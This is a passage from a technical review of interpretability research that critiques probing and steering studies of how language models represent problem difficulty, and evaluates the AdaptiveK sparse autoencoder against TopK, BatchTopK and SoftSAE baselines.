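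Separating those two requires test items that look alike but have different labels, or that look different but have the same label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) studies a different property, the capabilities a model would need to carry out a request, and includes 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Each label has three parts. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right for 60% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers based on single words, short phrases or sentence embeddings. The activations evidently contained information about the requests that those classifiers missed.

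None of the difficulty studies discussed so far reports a test like this, although the AMC data would allow one. A researcher could pair problems from the same contest and narrow topic that have similar lengths but very different success rates among contestants. The test would count how often the probe gives the harder problem the higher score. A probe that detects only topic or contest would be right about half the time. With 200 pairs, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a probe that ranked 60% of the pairs correctly would be clearly better than chance.

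## Interventions on the difficulty direction

Even if a probe could rank similar-looking problems by difficulty, that would not show that the model uses this information, for instance to set the length of its answer. Testing this requires changing the activations, either by removing the difficulty information or by steering along the difficulty direction.

Lugoloobi and Russell, Lee and colleagues, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli all tried steering or a similar intervention, but none of them removed the difficulty direction itself.

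### Removing a property

The standard removal test comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They wanted to know whether BERT uses grammatical properties when it predicts words, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Project the probe's directions out of the activations. For a single direction w, this replaces each activation h with h − (w·h / w·w) w.
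3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the layer that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.

Deleting anything from the activations can hurt performance, so a control experiment removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy with unaltered activations was 94%.

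| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

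A probe detects the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information doesn't reduce BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information lowers performance by 32 points, compared with only 4 for removing random directions. The largest drop, for grammatical relations, is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly everything, whichever dimensions are removed.

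The result also depends on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict, as it did in the table. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to predict a word from context.

Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the property (Spearman 0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

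A removal test can also miss information that the model uses. Deleting everything a linear probe can find may leave information encoded nonlinearly, and deleting a single direction may leave copies elsewhere. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably switched the language a model wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the language from the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore pairs removal, which tests whether information is necessary, with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to test whether the information is sufficient.

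### The best predictor and the direction that varies

The weights that best predict difficulty can point in a quite different direction from the one activations move in as problems get harder. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). The weights of an accurate decoder may not show where a brain function originates, which a surgeon needs to know when deciding which tissue to remove.

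In an invented example, a problem's difficulty and length are each either −1 or 1. The first of two coordinates, x₁, is the sum of difficulty and length, and the second, x₂, is length alone.

| Problem | Activation (x₁, x₂) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, short | (−2, −1) | −1 |
| Easy, long | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Hard, short | (0, −1) | 1 |
| Hard, long | (2, 1) | 1 |

The best probe has weights w = (1, −1) and predicts difficulty perfectly. Its second weight is as large as its first, although x₂ contains no information about difficulty. The second weight cancels the length in x₁. Going from an easy problem to a hard one of the same length moves the activation by (2, 0), so activations vary with difficulty along (1, 0), which some researchers call the encoding direction.

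One can recover it from the probe by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix C of the activations:

a = C w

Here C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C w = (1, 0). Least squares sets w = C⁻¹c, where c lists the covariance of each coordinate with difficulty, so multiplying w by C gives back c.

Steering with these two vectors can affect the model differently. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of the easy, short problem gives (0, −1), the activation of the hard, short one. Adding the probe's weights gives (−1, −2). Both raise the probe's output to 1, but no problem in the table has x₂ = −2. If a later layer reads length from x₂, adding the weights gives it the value for a problem shorter than any of the four, and that alone could change the model's answer.

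Removal has the same problem. Projecting out (1, −1) leaves the four activations at (−1.5, −1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, 1.5). Hard problems still have higher values than easy ones of the same length, so a new probe can partly predict difficulty, and a second round of removal would delete everything, including length. Projecting out (1, 0) deletes difficulty in one step and leaves length intact. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) finds that the repeated projections of amnesic probing make random changes to the activations. It recommends two more targeted methods, one of which removes the direction between the class averages, here (1, 0).

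Increasing the ridge penalty λ turns a probe's weights from the direction of C⁻¹c towards that of c, because (C + λI)⁻¹c approaches c/λ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a similar family of directions to find which work best for probing and which for steering. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on truthfulness and sentiment. Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated sentences.

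Lightly penalised directions predicted best, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between class averages. Steering worked best with directions closer to that difference in all six combinations of model and property. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in averages, but for sentiment the two were about equal.

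Probes sometimes steer a model better than the difference in averages does. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards following its system prompt when the user's instructions conflicted with it. The average of four probes raised the paper's compliance score to as high as 0.530, while the difference in averages reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* steered with a probe for whether the answer would be correct, a property close to model difficulty, and with six alternatives, including the difference in averages. Steering changed the outputs, but no method consistently changed the success rate on new questions. The tests were small, and one had only 12 tasks.

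### Two experiments with small transformers

When researchers train small models on artificial tasks, they know which information each task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. A probe could also read the depth, the number of open brackets, with a correlation of 0.67.

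Removing the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. The researchers repeated the test with a probe for the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the probe's top two dimensions did not reduce accuracy, while removing two random dimensions reduced it by 20 percentage points. Removing eight dimensions reduced accuracy by 1.5 points for the probe's top dimensions and 48.5 points for random ones. Preventing the second layer from attending to the matching bracket reduced accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

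This is a clear case of information that a probe can read but the output doesn't need. The evidence is limited, though, because the right closing bracket depends on which bracket is open, not on how deep the nesting is, so the accuracy measure could hardly have revealed a use of depth. Sharma and colleagues also appear to have removed the directions at the output of the last layer, where they fitted their probes, after attention had already found the matching bracket. When they instead removed probe directions from the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, attention to the matching bracket, normally about 0.98, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. This suggests that the model uses some of the information earlier, although they don't report results for random directions in this test.

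*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares probe directions and encoding directions in one experiment. Small transformers receive positions from 1 to 16, each with one of two labels, and predict further labels. In most sequences the label changes at a single boundary, but some require a richer rule with two boundaries. The researchers used a probe to estimate the evidence for the richer rule from the activations. They then added vectors to the activations and measured how many steps earlier or later the model's predictions switched to that rule.

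Pushing along C w shifted the switch, and larger pushes shifted it more. Pushing along the probe's weights had no effect, and neither did pushing along random vectors of the same length as those along C w. The probe's weights and C w were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.71 in the two-dimensional example.

The comparison favours the encoding directions, though, because Li and colleagues set the strength of each push by how far it moved the probe's output. The encoding directions have a cosine of 0.03 to 0.06 with the probe's weights, so a push along one of them has to be 17 to 33 times longer than a push along the weights to move the output by the same amount. The strongest push along the weights was therefore about as long as one of the weakest along an encoding direction.

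No direction met the criterion that the researchers had set in advance, which required a push that moves the probe's output by one unit to cause a shift of at least one step. In models that had lost the richer rule through further training, a push 32 times as strong along the encoding direction cut the delay from 6.4 steps to 3.1. The effect was not selective, because the push also made the models switch on sequences with a single boundary.

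### Steering a mathematics model towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell used the weight vector w of their AMC probe as a steering vector. They added αw, with α between −3 and 3, to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while it answered the MATH500 problems. Negative values of α push towards "easy". If w is the raw weight vector, adding αw changes the probe's prediction by α‖w‖², so α = 3 doesn't mean three units of difficulty.

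Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most clearly at α = −3. It also made answers shorter and increased the amount of Python code in them. Steering towards "hard" made answers longer and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at α = 1, where accuracy on hard problems rose.

In the paper's main example, n positive numbers sum to 96, their squares sum to 144 and their cubes sum to 216, and the model has to find the possible values of n. Since 144² = 96 × 216, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds with equality, so every number is 3/2 and n is 64. At α = −3, the model wrote code and answered 64. Both without steering and at α = 3, it repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit.

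Lugoloobi and Russell describe this as steering that reduces hallucination, but the unsteered model got stuck in a loop rather than making a false statement or a mathematical mistake. Steering that breaks such loops will raise accuracy and shorten answers even if it is unrelated to difficulty. Elsewhere in the paper, the unsteered model solves 64.7% of MATH500, so loops can affect at most about a third of its answers, but that leaves room for a large gain. Reporting how many answers hit the length limit at each steering strength, and the accuracy on the rest, would show how much of the improvement comes from breaking loops.

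The researchers don't report steering with random directions. Steering towards "hard" is a partial substitute for that control. The vector has the same length and mostly lowers accuracy, so the effect depends on the direction. But difficulty may not be the relevant property. The extra code suggests that the vector may also push the model towards a different style of answer, and that style could account for the change in accuracy.

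Higher accuracy is also odd if the vector makes the model treat problems as easier. That might lead the model to write less, but we would expect it to make more mistakes on hard problems. Lugoloobi and Russell tested steering on one model and say that the effects may be specific to it.

### Scaling attention heads

Lee and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each gather information from earlier tokens separately. To find the heads relevant to difficulty, they took the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, set every head but one to zero, and measured how far the remaining output z lies along the probe's weights:

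s = z·w / ‖w‖

They averaged this score over problems at level 9 of DeepMath and subtracted the average for level 3. Heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 scored higher on hard problems, and heads 10 to 13 on easy ones. To raise the predicted difficulty, they then rescaled the output H of each head i:

- Hᵢ → 2 Hᵢ for the "hard" heads
- Hᵢ → 0.1 Hᵢ for the "easy" heads

Swapping the two factors lowers the prediction. The average prediction for level 3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8 or fell to 1.6, and the average for level 9 problems rose from 9.6 to 10.2 or fell to 7.1.

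Lee and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads specialise in perceiving difficulty. But the heads' outputs add directly to the probe's input vector, and the researchers chose the heads by how much they add to the probe's score. Doubling the output of a head that raises the score will raise it further, unless the rest of the layer cancels the change. The same procedure would give much the same result for a probe that detected topic.

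The model's architecture also gives reason to doubt that these heads inform its reasoning. The last layer's output at a token is used only to predict the next token, because no layer comes after it and attention at later tokens uses vectors computed before that output. The heads can therefore affect the next token, but they can't pass an estimate of difficulty to any other part of the network.

The answer lengths also conflict with the intended interpretation. Without intervention, Qwen wrote an average of 809 tokens for level 3 problems and 1,108 for level 4. Raising the predicted difficulty of level 3 problems to 3.8, above the 3.5 that the probe gives to unaltered level 4 problems, shortened the answers to 692 tokens. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model gives up early on problems that seem hard, but at these levels, harder problems mostly get longer answers when there is no intervention.

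The revised paper repeats the experiment with separate data for training the probe, choosing the heads and measuring the effect. It also scales random heads and heads whose activations are similar in size to those of the chosen heads. The table shows the average change in the difficulty that a new probe predicts. This change should be negative in the first three rows and positive in the last three.

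| Aim | Heads scaled | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Easier | Similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Easier | Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder | Selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Harder | Similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Harder | Random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

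Lee and colleagues say the controls had much weaker effects than the selected heads, or effects in the opposite direction. This is true of the attempts to make problems seem easier in the DeepSeek model and Llama, but not in Qwen, where random heads lowered the prediction nearly three times as much as the selected ones. When the aim was to make problems seem harder, Qwen's selected heads slightly lowered the prediction instead of raising it, and Llama's hardly changed it. In the DeepSeek model, heads of similar size raised the prediction more than twice as much as the selected heads did, and also raised it by 0.537 when the aim was to lower it.

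In Qwen, the model used in the original experiment, predicted difficulty fell by 0.135 levels, compared with 1.1 to 2.5 levels originally. Most of the original effect seems to have come from using the same probe to choose the heads and measure the result.

The effects on answer length are stronger evidence that the heads matter, because length is a property of the output. Lee and colleagues report these differences in average length:

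| Model | Aim | Compared with | Difference in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Easier | No intervention | −108 |
| Qwen | Easier | Random heads | −90 |
| Qwen | Easier | Heads of similar size | −89 |
| Qwen | Harder | Heads of similar size | +36 |
| DeepSeek | Easier | Heads of similar size | −49 |
| DeepSeek | Harder | Heads of similar size | −101 |
| Llama | Harder | No intervention | +267 |
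| Llama | Harder | Random heads | +365 |
| Llama | Harder | Heads of similar size | +289 |

All nine differences are statistically significant (p < 0.006). The selected heads clearly affect answer length, but the direction varies. Making problems seem harder lengthened answers in Llama but shortened them in the DeepSeek model. Making problems seem easier also shortened the DeepSeek model's answers.

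Changes in answer length also did not follow changes in the probe's predicted difficulty. In Llama, the intervention meant to make problems seem harder changed predicted difficulty by 0.003 but lengthened answers by 267 tokens. In Qwen, intervening on the selected heads shortened answers by 108 tokens, 90 tokens more than intervening on random heads, even though the random heads lowered predicted difficulty more. If predicted difficulty controlled length, larger changes in one should have come with larger changes in the other. The heads probably affect length in some other way, for instance by making the model more or less likely to end its answer.

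### Steering up Bloom's taxonomy

Raimondi and Gabbrielli steered with a difference in averages. For questions at level ℓ of Bloom's taxonomy, the vector is the average activation for Create, the highest level, minus the average for level ℓ:

v = μ(Create) − μ(ℓ)

In one experiment, researchers added the difficulty direction v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations at one layer of one model, then measured the effect with a probe on the steered activations. The probe's predicted level rose by about 1 to 1.5 on average, and by more at higher strengths.

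This rise in the predicted level is close to guaranteed. At α = 1, the vector moves the average activation for level ℓ exactly onto the average for Create, so any probe that distinguishes the two levels at that layer will tend to predict a higher level. Probing a few layers later changes little, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the shift mostly persists. The rise is modest given that the five lower levels are on average three levels below Create. The same procedure would work for any property that a linear probe can detect, whether or not the model uses that property.

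Raimondi and Gabbrielli accept that the shift is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a causal role. They give examples of steered text because, they say, no automatic classifier can reliably assign Bloom levels to model-generated text. At layer 5, steering changed a continuation about histograms and bar graphs from a list of further questions to one about interpreting the data in a graph. At layer 20, the same steering strength produced doubled words such as "graph graph interpretation interpretation", and very strong steering at other settings had a similar effect.

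In both cases, the probe still showed a higher cognitive level. Since its score rose even as the text became unreadable, the score can't show that the model is doing more demanding thinking. The readable examples are more relevant, but a few selected continuations can't rule out that the vector mainly changes wording. Human raters could compare steered text, unsteered text, and text steered with a random vector of the same length, without knowing which is which.

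The vector may also partly reflect where the questions came from, because every Create question was a student's query and many of the lower-level questions may come from textbooks.

### A more convincing experiment

A better experiment would begin with a prediction about the output. Suppose a model writes an average of 800 tokens for level 3 geometry problems and 1,100 for level 4 ones, and sets the length by difficulty. Subtracting the average level 3 activation from the average level 4 activation gives a vector, and using only geometry problems reduces the effect of topic on it. Adding this vector to the activations on a level 3 problem should lengthen the answer by about 300 tokens. Removing the same direction should shrink the 300-token gap while leaving the model able to solve the problems it solved before.

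The researchers would choose the layer and strength on one set of problems and measure the effect on another. They would compare the difficulty vector with random vectors scaled to have the same side effect on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. If the difficulty vector were no different from the random ones, it would have a 5% chance of beating all 19 of them. Random vectors are a weak comparison, though, because most of them do very little. A harder test would be to compare it with a vector from algebra to geometry problems of the same difficulty, or from short problems to long ones. The researchers would need to count loops and answers that hit the length limit separately.

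Patching would allow an even closer comparison. The equations x² − 62y² = 1 and x² − 61y² = 1 differ by one digit, but the second is far harder to solve in positive integers. Researchers could replace only the component of the first problem's activation along the difficulty direction with the same component from the second. If the model uses that direction, it should then approach the easy equation as it does the hard one, perhaps by trying a general method before small values of y. Testing a few hundred such pairs in several unrelated models would be enough to distinguish a real effect from chance.

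## Setting the sparsity of an autoencoder by predicted complexity

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao and colleagues use a probe's predictions of complexity to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that can use more features for passages with higher predicted complexity. The language model stays frozen throughout, so its behaviour doesn't change.

A large benefit from setting sparsity this way could show that predicted complexity is a good guide to how many features an activation needs, but the published evidence for this is weak. Even a large benefit wouldn't show that the model uses complexity when it writes.

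### Sparse autoencoders and the TopK rule

An SAE approximates each activation x by adding up a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the two steps as

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The decoder W_dec multiplies each remaining feature's vector by its strength and adds the results to the constant b to produce x̂. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

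Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept. For example, one AdaptiveK feature for Gemma-2-9B raises the scores of "title", "Titles" and the German "Titel" as next tokens.

Earlier SAEs kept every positive strength and added a penalty on the sum of the strengths. This penalty shrinks all the strengths towards zero, and researchers have to find its right setting by trial and error. TopK doesn't need the penalty because k sets the number of active features directly. But it uses the same number of features for every activation, which Gao and colleagues consider "likely suboptimal". They would prefer to fix only the average number.

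An invented example with a dictionary of four features shows why. If the feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the strengths that TopK drops.

| Passage | Strengths | Error with 2 features each | Error with 1 and 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | 5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Physics abstract | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
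| **Total** | | **10.05** | **1.21** |

Each column uses four features in total, but moving one feature from the weather report to the physics abstract cuts the error by 88%. If the two passages' feature strengths were swapped, giving three features to the physics abstract would raise the total error to 19.01. Setting k by complexity therefore helps only if complex passages have more strong features.

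### From a complexity score to a number of features

Yao and colleagues pass the probe's predicted score c through an S-shaped curve:

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−s(c/10 − 0.5)))

Dividing the predicted score by 10 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, k_min is 20, k_max is 320 and the steepness s is 6. For a predicted score of 3.18, the exponent is −6 × (0.318 − 0.5) = 1.09, so k is 20 + 300/(1 + e^1.09), or about 95. A score of 5.39 gives 187 features and a score of 9.19 gives 298. All three results match the paper's examples.

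The curve never reaches its nominal limits, since a score of 0 gives 34 features and a score of 10 gives 306. Errors in the probe's predictions carry over to k. The passage with a predicted score of 3.18 had an actual score of 1.2, which would have given it 48 features. k is also only an upper limit. The passage allotted 298 features activated 242, presumably because the other strengths weren't positive.

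One appendix describes the curve differently, with a steepness of 0.6 and a midpoint at 80 features. The steepness may differ only in units, because 0.6 per point on the original scale equals 6 on the rescaled one. The midpoint conflicts with the formula, which gives 170 features at the middle of the scale and 80 at a score of about 2.7. The published examples fit the formula.

### Three phases of training

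Training starts with the ridge probe, which Yao and colleagues fit to GPT-4.1-mini's scores. They then freeze the probe and train the SAE with the loss

L(SAE) = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.005 · ‖z‖₁/‖x‖ + (1/32) · L(aux)

The middle term penalizes the sum of the strengths relative to the length of the activation, so AdaptiveK brings back a penalty that TopK had made unnecessary. The last term gives unused features a training signal. Gao and colleagues found that without measures like this, up to 90% of the features in their SAEs stopped activating during training.

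In the last phase, the researchers train the SAE and the probe together:

L(joint) = L(SAE) + 0.9 · (L(probe) + δ · L(deviation))

L(probe) is the probe's error on the complexity scores. L(deviation) measures how far the probe's weights and constant have moved from their original values. The factor δ starts at 0.2 and stays between 0.01 and 0.5. It falls when the probe's error is dropping quickly and rises otherwise.

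In the published formulas, the reconstruction error can barely affect the probe, although Yao and colleagues say the deviation penalty stops the error from corrupting it. A tiny change in the probe's weights usually leaves k at the same whole number, so the error doesn't change and its gradient with respect to those weights is zero. The last phase therefore probably just fits the probe to the same scores for a little longer.

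Training is also very short. The SAE trains on only the last token of each passage, which gives 250,000 activations, or about 122 steps at 2,048 activations per step. The probe stays frozen for the first 110 steps.

### Comparison with seven other autoencoders

Yao and colleagues compare AdaptiveK with two versions of the original ReLU design and with TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka SAEs. They give every SAE 16,384 features and train each type at several levels of sparsity. They report that across eight language models, for a given number of active features, AdaptiveK has the lowest reconstruction error, explains the most variance and best preserves the direction of the activations. Some of the other types match it, but only with more than ten times as many active features.

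They also use measures from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, which test whether the features are useful.

| Measure | What it tests | Result for AdaptiveK |
|---|---|---|
| Feature absorption | whether a feature such as "starts with S" fails on some words because narrower features replace it | less absorption than SAEBench's own SAEs |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether deleting a few features makes a classifier of professions stop relying on gender | best of the types compared |
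| Targeted probe perturbation | whether deleting one class's features leaves other classes intact | better than most; Matryoshka also does well |
| RAVEL | whether one can change the country of Paris to Japan while its language stays French | 0.62, well above TopK and Matryoshka at similar sparsity |
| Sparse probing | how well a few features predict a concept | slightly below Matryoshka |

The absorption result depends partly on sparsity. In TopK SAEs that Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained for *SoftSAE*, the absorption score falls from 0.255 with 20 active features to 0.060 with 160. AdaptiveK averages 214 features on Gemma-2-2B, so it should have a low score however it sets k. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several levels of sparsity for this reason. A barely trained SAE may also have few of the narrow features that cause absorption.

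AdaptiveK took 11,084 minutes to train on Gemma-2-2B, about 20% less than the other autoencoder types at one sparsity setting each. Yao and colleagues add that the others need six runs to cover six levels of sparsity, while AdaptiveK needs only one. But AdaptiveK also has a sparsity setting, k_max. Raising it from 320 to 640 increases the average k from 214 to 415 and the share of variance explained from 0.743 to 0.789, so users still have to choose between sparsity and accuracy.

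The training times are also a poor measure of the SAEs themselves. At each step, the language model has to process 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens in total, before the SAE can update. This work is the same for every type of SAE, and researchers can save the activations and reuse them for all six runs.

The largest problem is how little training AdaptiveK received. It trained on 250,000 activations, while SAEBench's SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, 2,000 times as many. Yao and colleagues attribute their smaller training set to the cost of scoring passages and present the results as a sign of efficiency. They trained the baselines on the same 250,000 activations, which is fair in one sense, but the results may mostly show which SAE learns fastest in its first 122 steps.

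That could depend on settings unrelated to complexity. AdaptiveK raises its learning rate to the full value over 15 steps, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps for the baselines. Stępień and colleagues use 1,000 steps on Gemma-2-2B. If the baselines also used 1,000, their learning rate would have reached only about an eighth of its full value by the end of training.

The scores suggest that all of these SAEs could improve a great deal. With an average of 214 features, AdaptiveK explains 74.3% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations according to one table and 80% according to another, although both appear to describe the same settings. The TopK SAEs that Stępień and colleagues trained for about 146,000 steps explain 82.8% with 20 features, about a tenth as many. The two studies use different text and different tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

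### How much of the gain comes from complexity

Yao and colleagues show that k rises almost linearly with rated complexity. Because their formula makes k increase with predicted complexity, this result confirms only that the probe works. They also take it as confirmation that complex texts correctly receive more features. One could test whether complex texts need more features by training an ordinary TopK SAE and checking whether its errors are larger on complex passages.

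The AdaptiveK paper also describes existing SAEs, including BatchTopK, as using a fixed number of features regardless of the input. Of the seven baselines, only TopK does this. The other six let the number vary between activations, so AdaptiveK's advantage over them can't come simply from having a variable number.

Yao and colleagues came closest to testing the complexity signal in an experiment on Gemma-2-2B that varied the steepness of the curve. A shallow curve gives every passage a similar number of features (k), while a steep one makes k depend strongly on predicted complexity. If predicted complexity is a good guide to how many features a passage needs, a steeper curve should improve reconstruction.

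Steeper curves also raise the average k, and more features improve reconstruction regardless of which passages get them. The last column shows an estimate of this effect, starting from the result at steepness 2. The estimate is based on the experiment that varied k_max, where an average of 99 extra features raised the variance explained by 0.025.

| Steepness | Range of k | Average k | Variance explained | Expected from average k alone |
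|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 to 225 | 188 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 118 to 267 | 203 | 0.741 | 0.742 |
| 6 | 96 to 291 | 214 | 0.743 | 0.745 |
| 8 | 80 to 304 | 222 | 0.743 | 0.747 |
| 12 | 58 to 315 | 232 | 0.742 | 0.749 |

Yao and colleagues conclude from the small differences that the method is robust to the choice of steepness. The small differences are also evidence that it hardly matters whether complex passages get many more features than simple ones. The variance explained rises by at most 0.005, less than the extra features alone would be expected to add. That expected gain is a rough estimate, because raising k_max also widened the range of k. An SAE with so little training also might not show a benefit that would appear later.

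If complexity adds this little, it can't explain why other SAEs need ten times as many features to match AdaptiveK. The penalty on strengths and the training settings are more likely explanations.

The paper reports none of the controls that would settle whether varying k helps. The simplest would be to run the same training code with k fixed at 214 for every passage. If this did as well as AdaptiveK, varying k would have no benefit.

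Another control would shuffle the predicted scores between passages, which keeps the average and spread of k but removes any connection to complexity. AdaptiveK should beat both this control and a constant k. Beating only the shuffled version would be weak evidence. Each extra feature usually helps less than the one before, so random variation in k does some harm, and even a poor guide to k could beat the shuffled version while doing worse than a constant k.

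If AdaptiveK passed those tests, it would still be unclear whether complexity was responsible. The probe's predictions might correlate with the length of the activation vector, or with how hard the activation is to reconstruct. Setting k directly from either quantity, while keeping the average k the same, would show whether researchers need complexity scores.

### Varying the number of features without labels

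The toy example can be solved without scores. Keeping the four largest strengths across the two passages (5, 3, 3 and 3) gives one feature to the weather report and three to the physics abstract. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, do this for every training batch. They keep the n × k largest strengths in a batch of n activations, so each activation keeps k features on average. After training, they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold so that an activation's features don't depend on the others in its batch.

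This rule minimizes total error for a given number of features when the feature vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. Real feature vectors overlap, so the rule is only an approximation. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) independently proposed nearly the same rule and a variant that assigns each feature to the tokens where it is strongest. On GPT-2 small, the variant preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at the same sparsity.

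Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on a billion tokens and found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK. The number of active features per token varied from one to more than 80. It was lowest on the marker that opens each text, whose activation is always the same and so contains little information.

This example also shows a weakness in AdaptiveK's approach. The complexity scores describe a whole passage, but the number of features that an activation needs can depend on the token. A passage on particle physics may have a high complexity score but end on a comma, whose activation may need few features.

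Letting the number of active features vary between tokens doesn't always improve reconstruction. Gao and colleagues allowed this in SAEs trained with TopK by replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold. At best, reconstruction was about as good as with a fixed k.

Another method already sets k from the length of the activation. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) use the fact that if the feature vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the sum of the squared feature strengths roughly equals the squared length of the activation. Their rule, Top-AFA, adds features from strongest to weakest until that sum matches the squared length. On GPT-2, it reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK at two of the three layers tested. This required an extra loss term that pulls the two quantities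 together, and with other weights for that term, Top-AFA did worse than ordinary TopK.

The closest method to AdaptiveK is SoftSAE, which also predicts k from the activation and passes the prediction through an S-shaped curve:

k = k_max / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

Here f is a small network that Stępień and colleagues train together with the SAE, without any complexity scores. During training, they replace the hard cut-off with a smooth one, so that training can adjust k to reduce the reconstruction error. They also penalize an average k above a target. SoftSAE can therefore learn whatever allocation of k across inputs best reduces the error, whether or not it follows complexity.

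The table shows the share of variance that each type of SAE explained in activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries of increasing size.

| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.818 | 0.821 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.874 |
| 160 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.891 |
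| 320 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.914 | 0.920 |

SoftSAE explains slightly less variance than TopK at every target, although it can vary k between activations. It also uses 5% to 10% fewer features than the target, which accounts for only part of the gap. BatchTopK matches TopK with 3% to 6% fewer features. With enough training, varying k seems to save a few percent of the features, far less than the tenfold difference in the AdaptiveK paper.

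In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than other types but separate concepts much better, so reconstruction alone is not enough to judge an SAE. SoftSAE's results on concept separation are mixed. With a target of 320, it has less absorption than the other three types and the best score on targeted probe perturbation (0.250, compared with 0.174 for TopK). With a target of 80, it scores lower than TopK on targeted probe perturbation (0.017 compared with 0.026). SoftSAE takes about six hours to train on Gemma-2-2B, compared with two and a half for the others.

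Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and list AdaptiveK as one of several ways to allocate features. They don't rerun AdaptiveK, but they advise matching average sparsity and training data when comparing methods, and warn against ranking them by reconstruction alone. They cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50. The choice of k can therefore greatly affect whether an SAE finds the right features, even if it has little effect on reconstruction.

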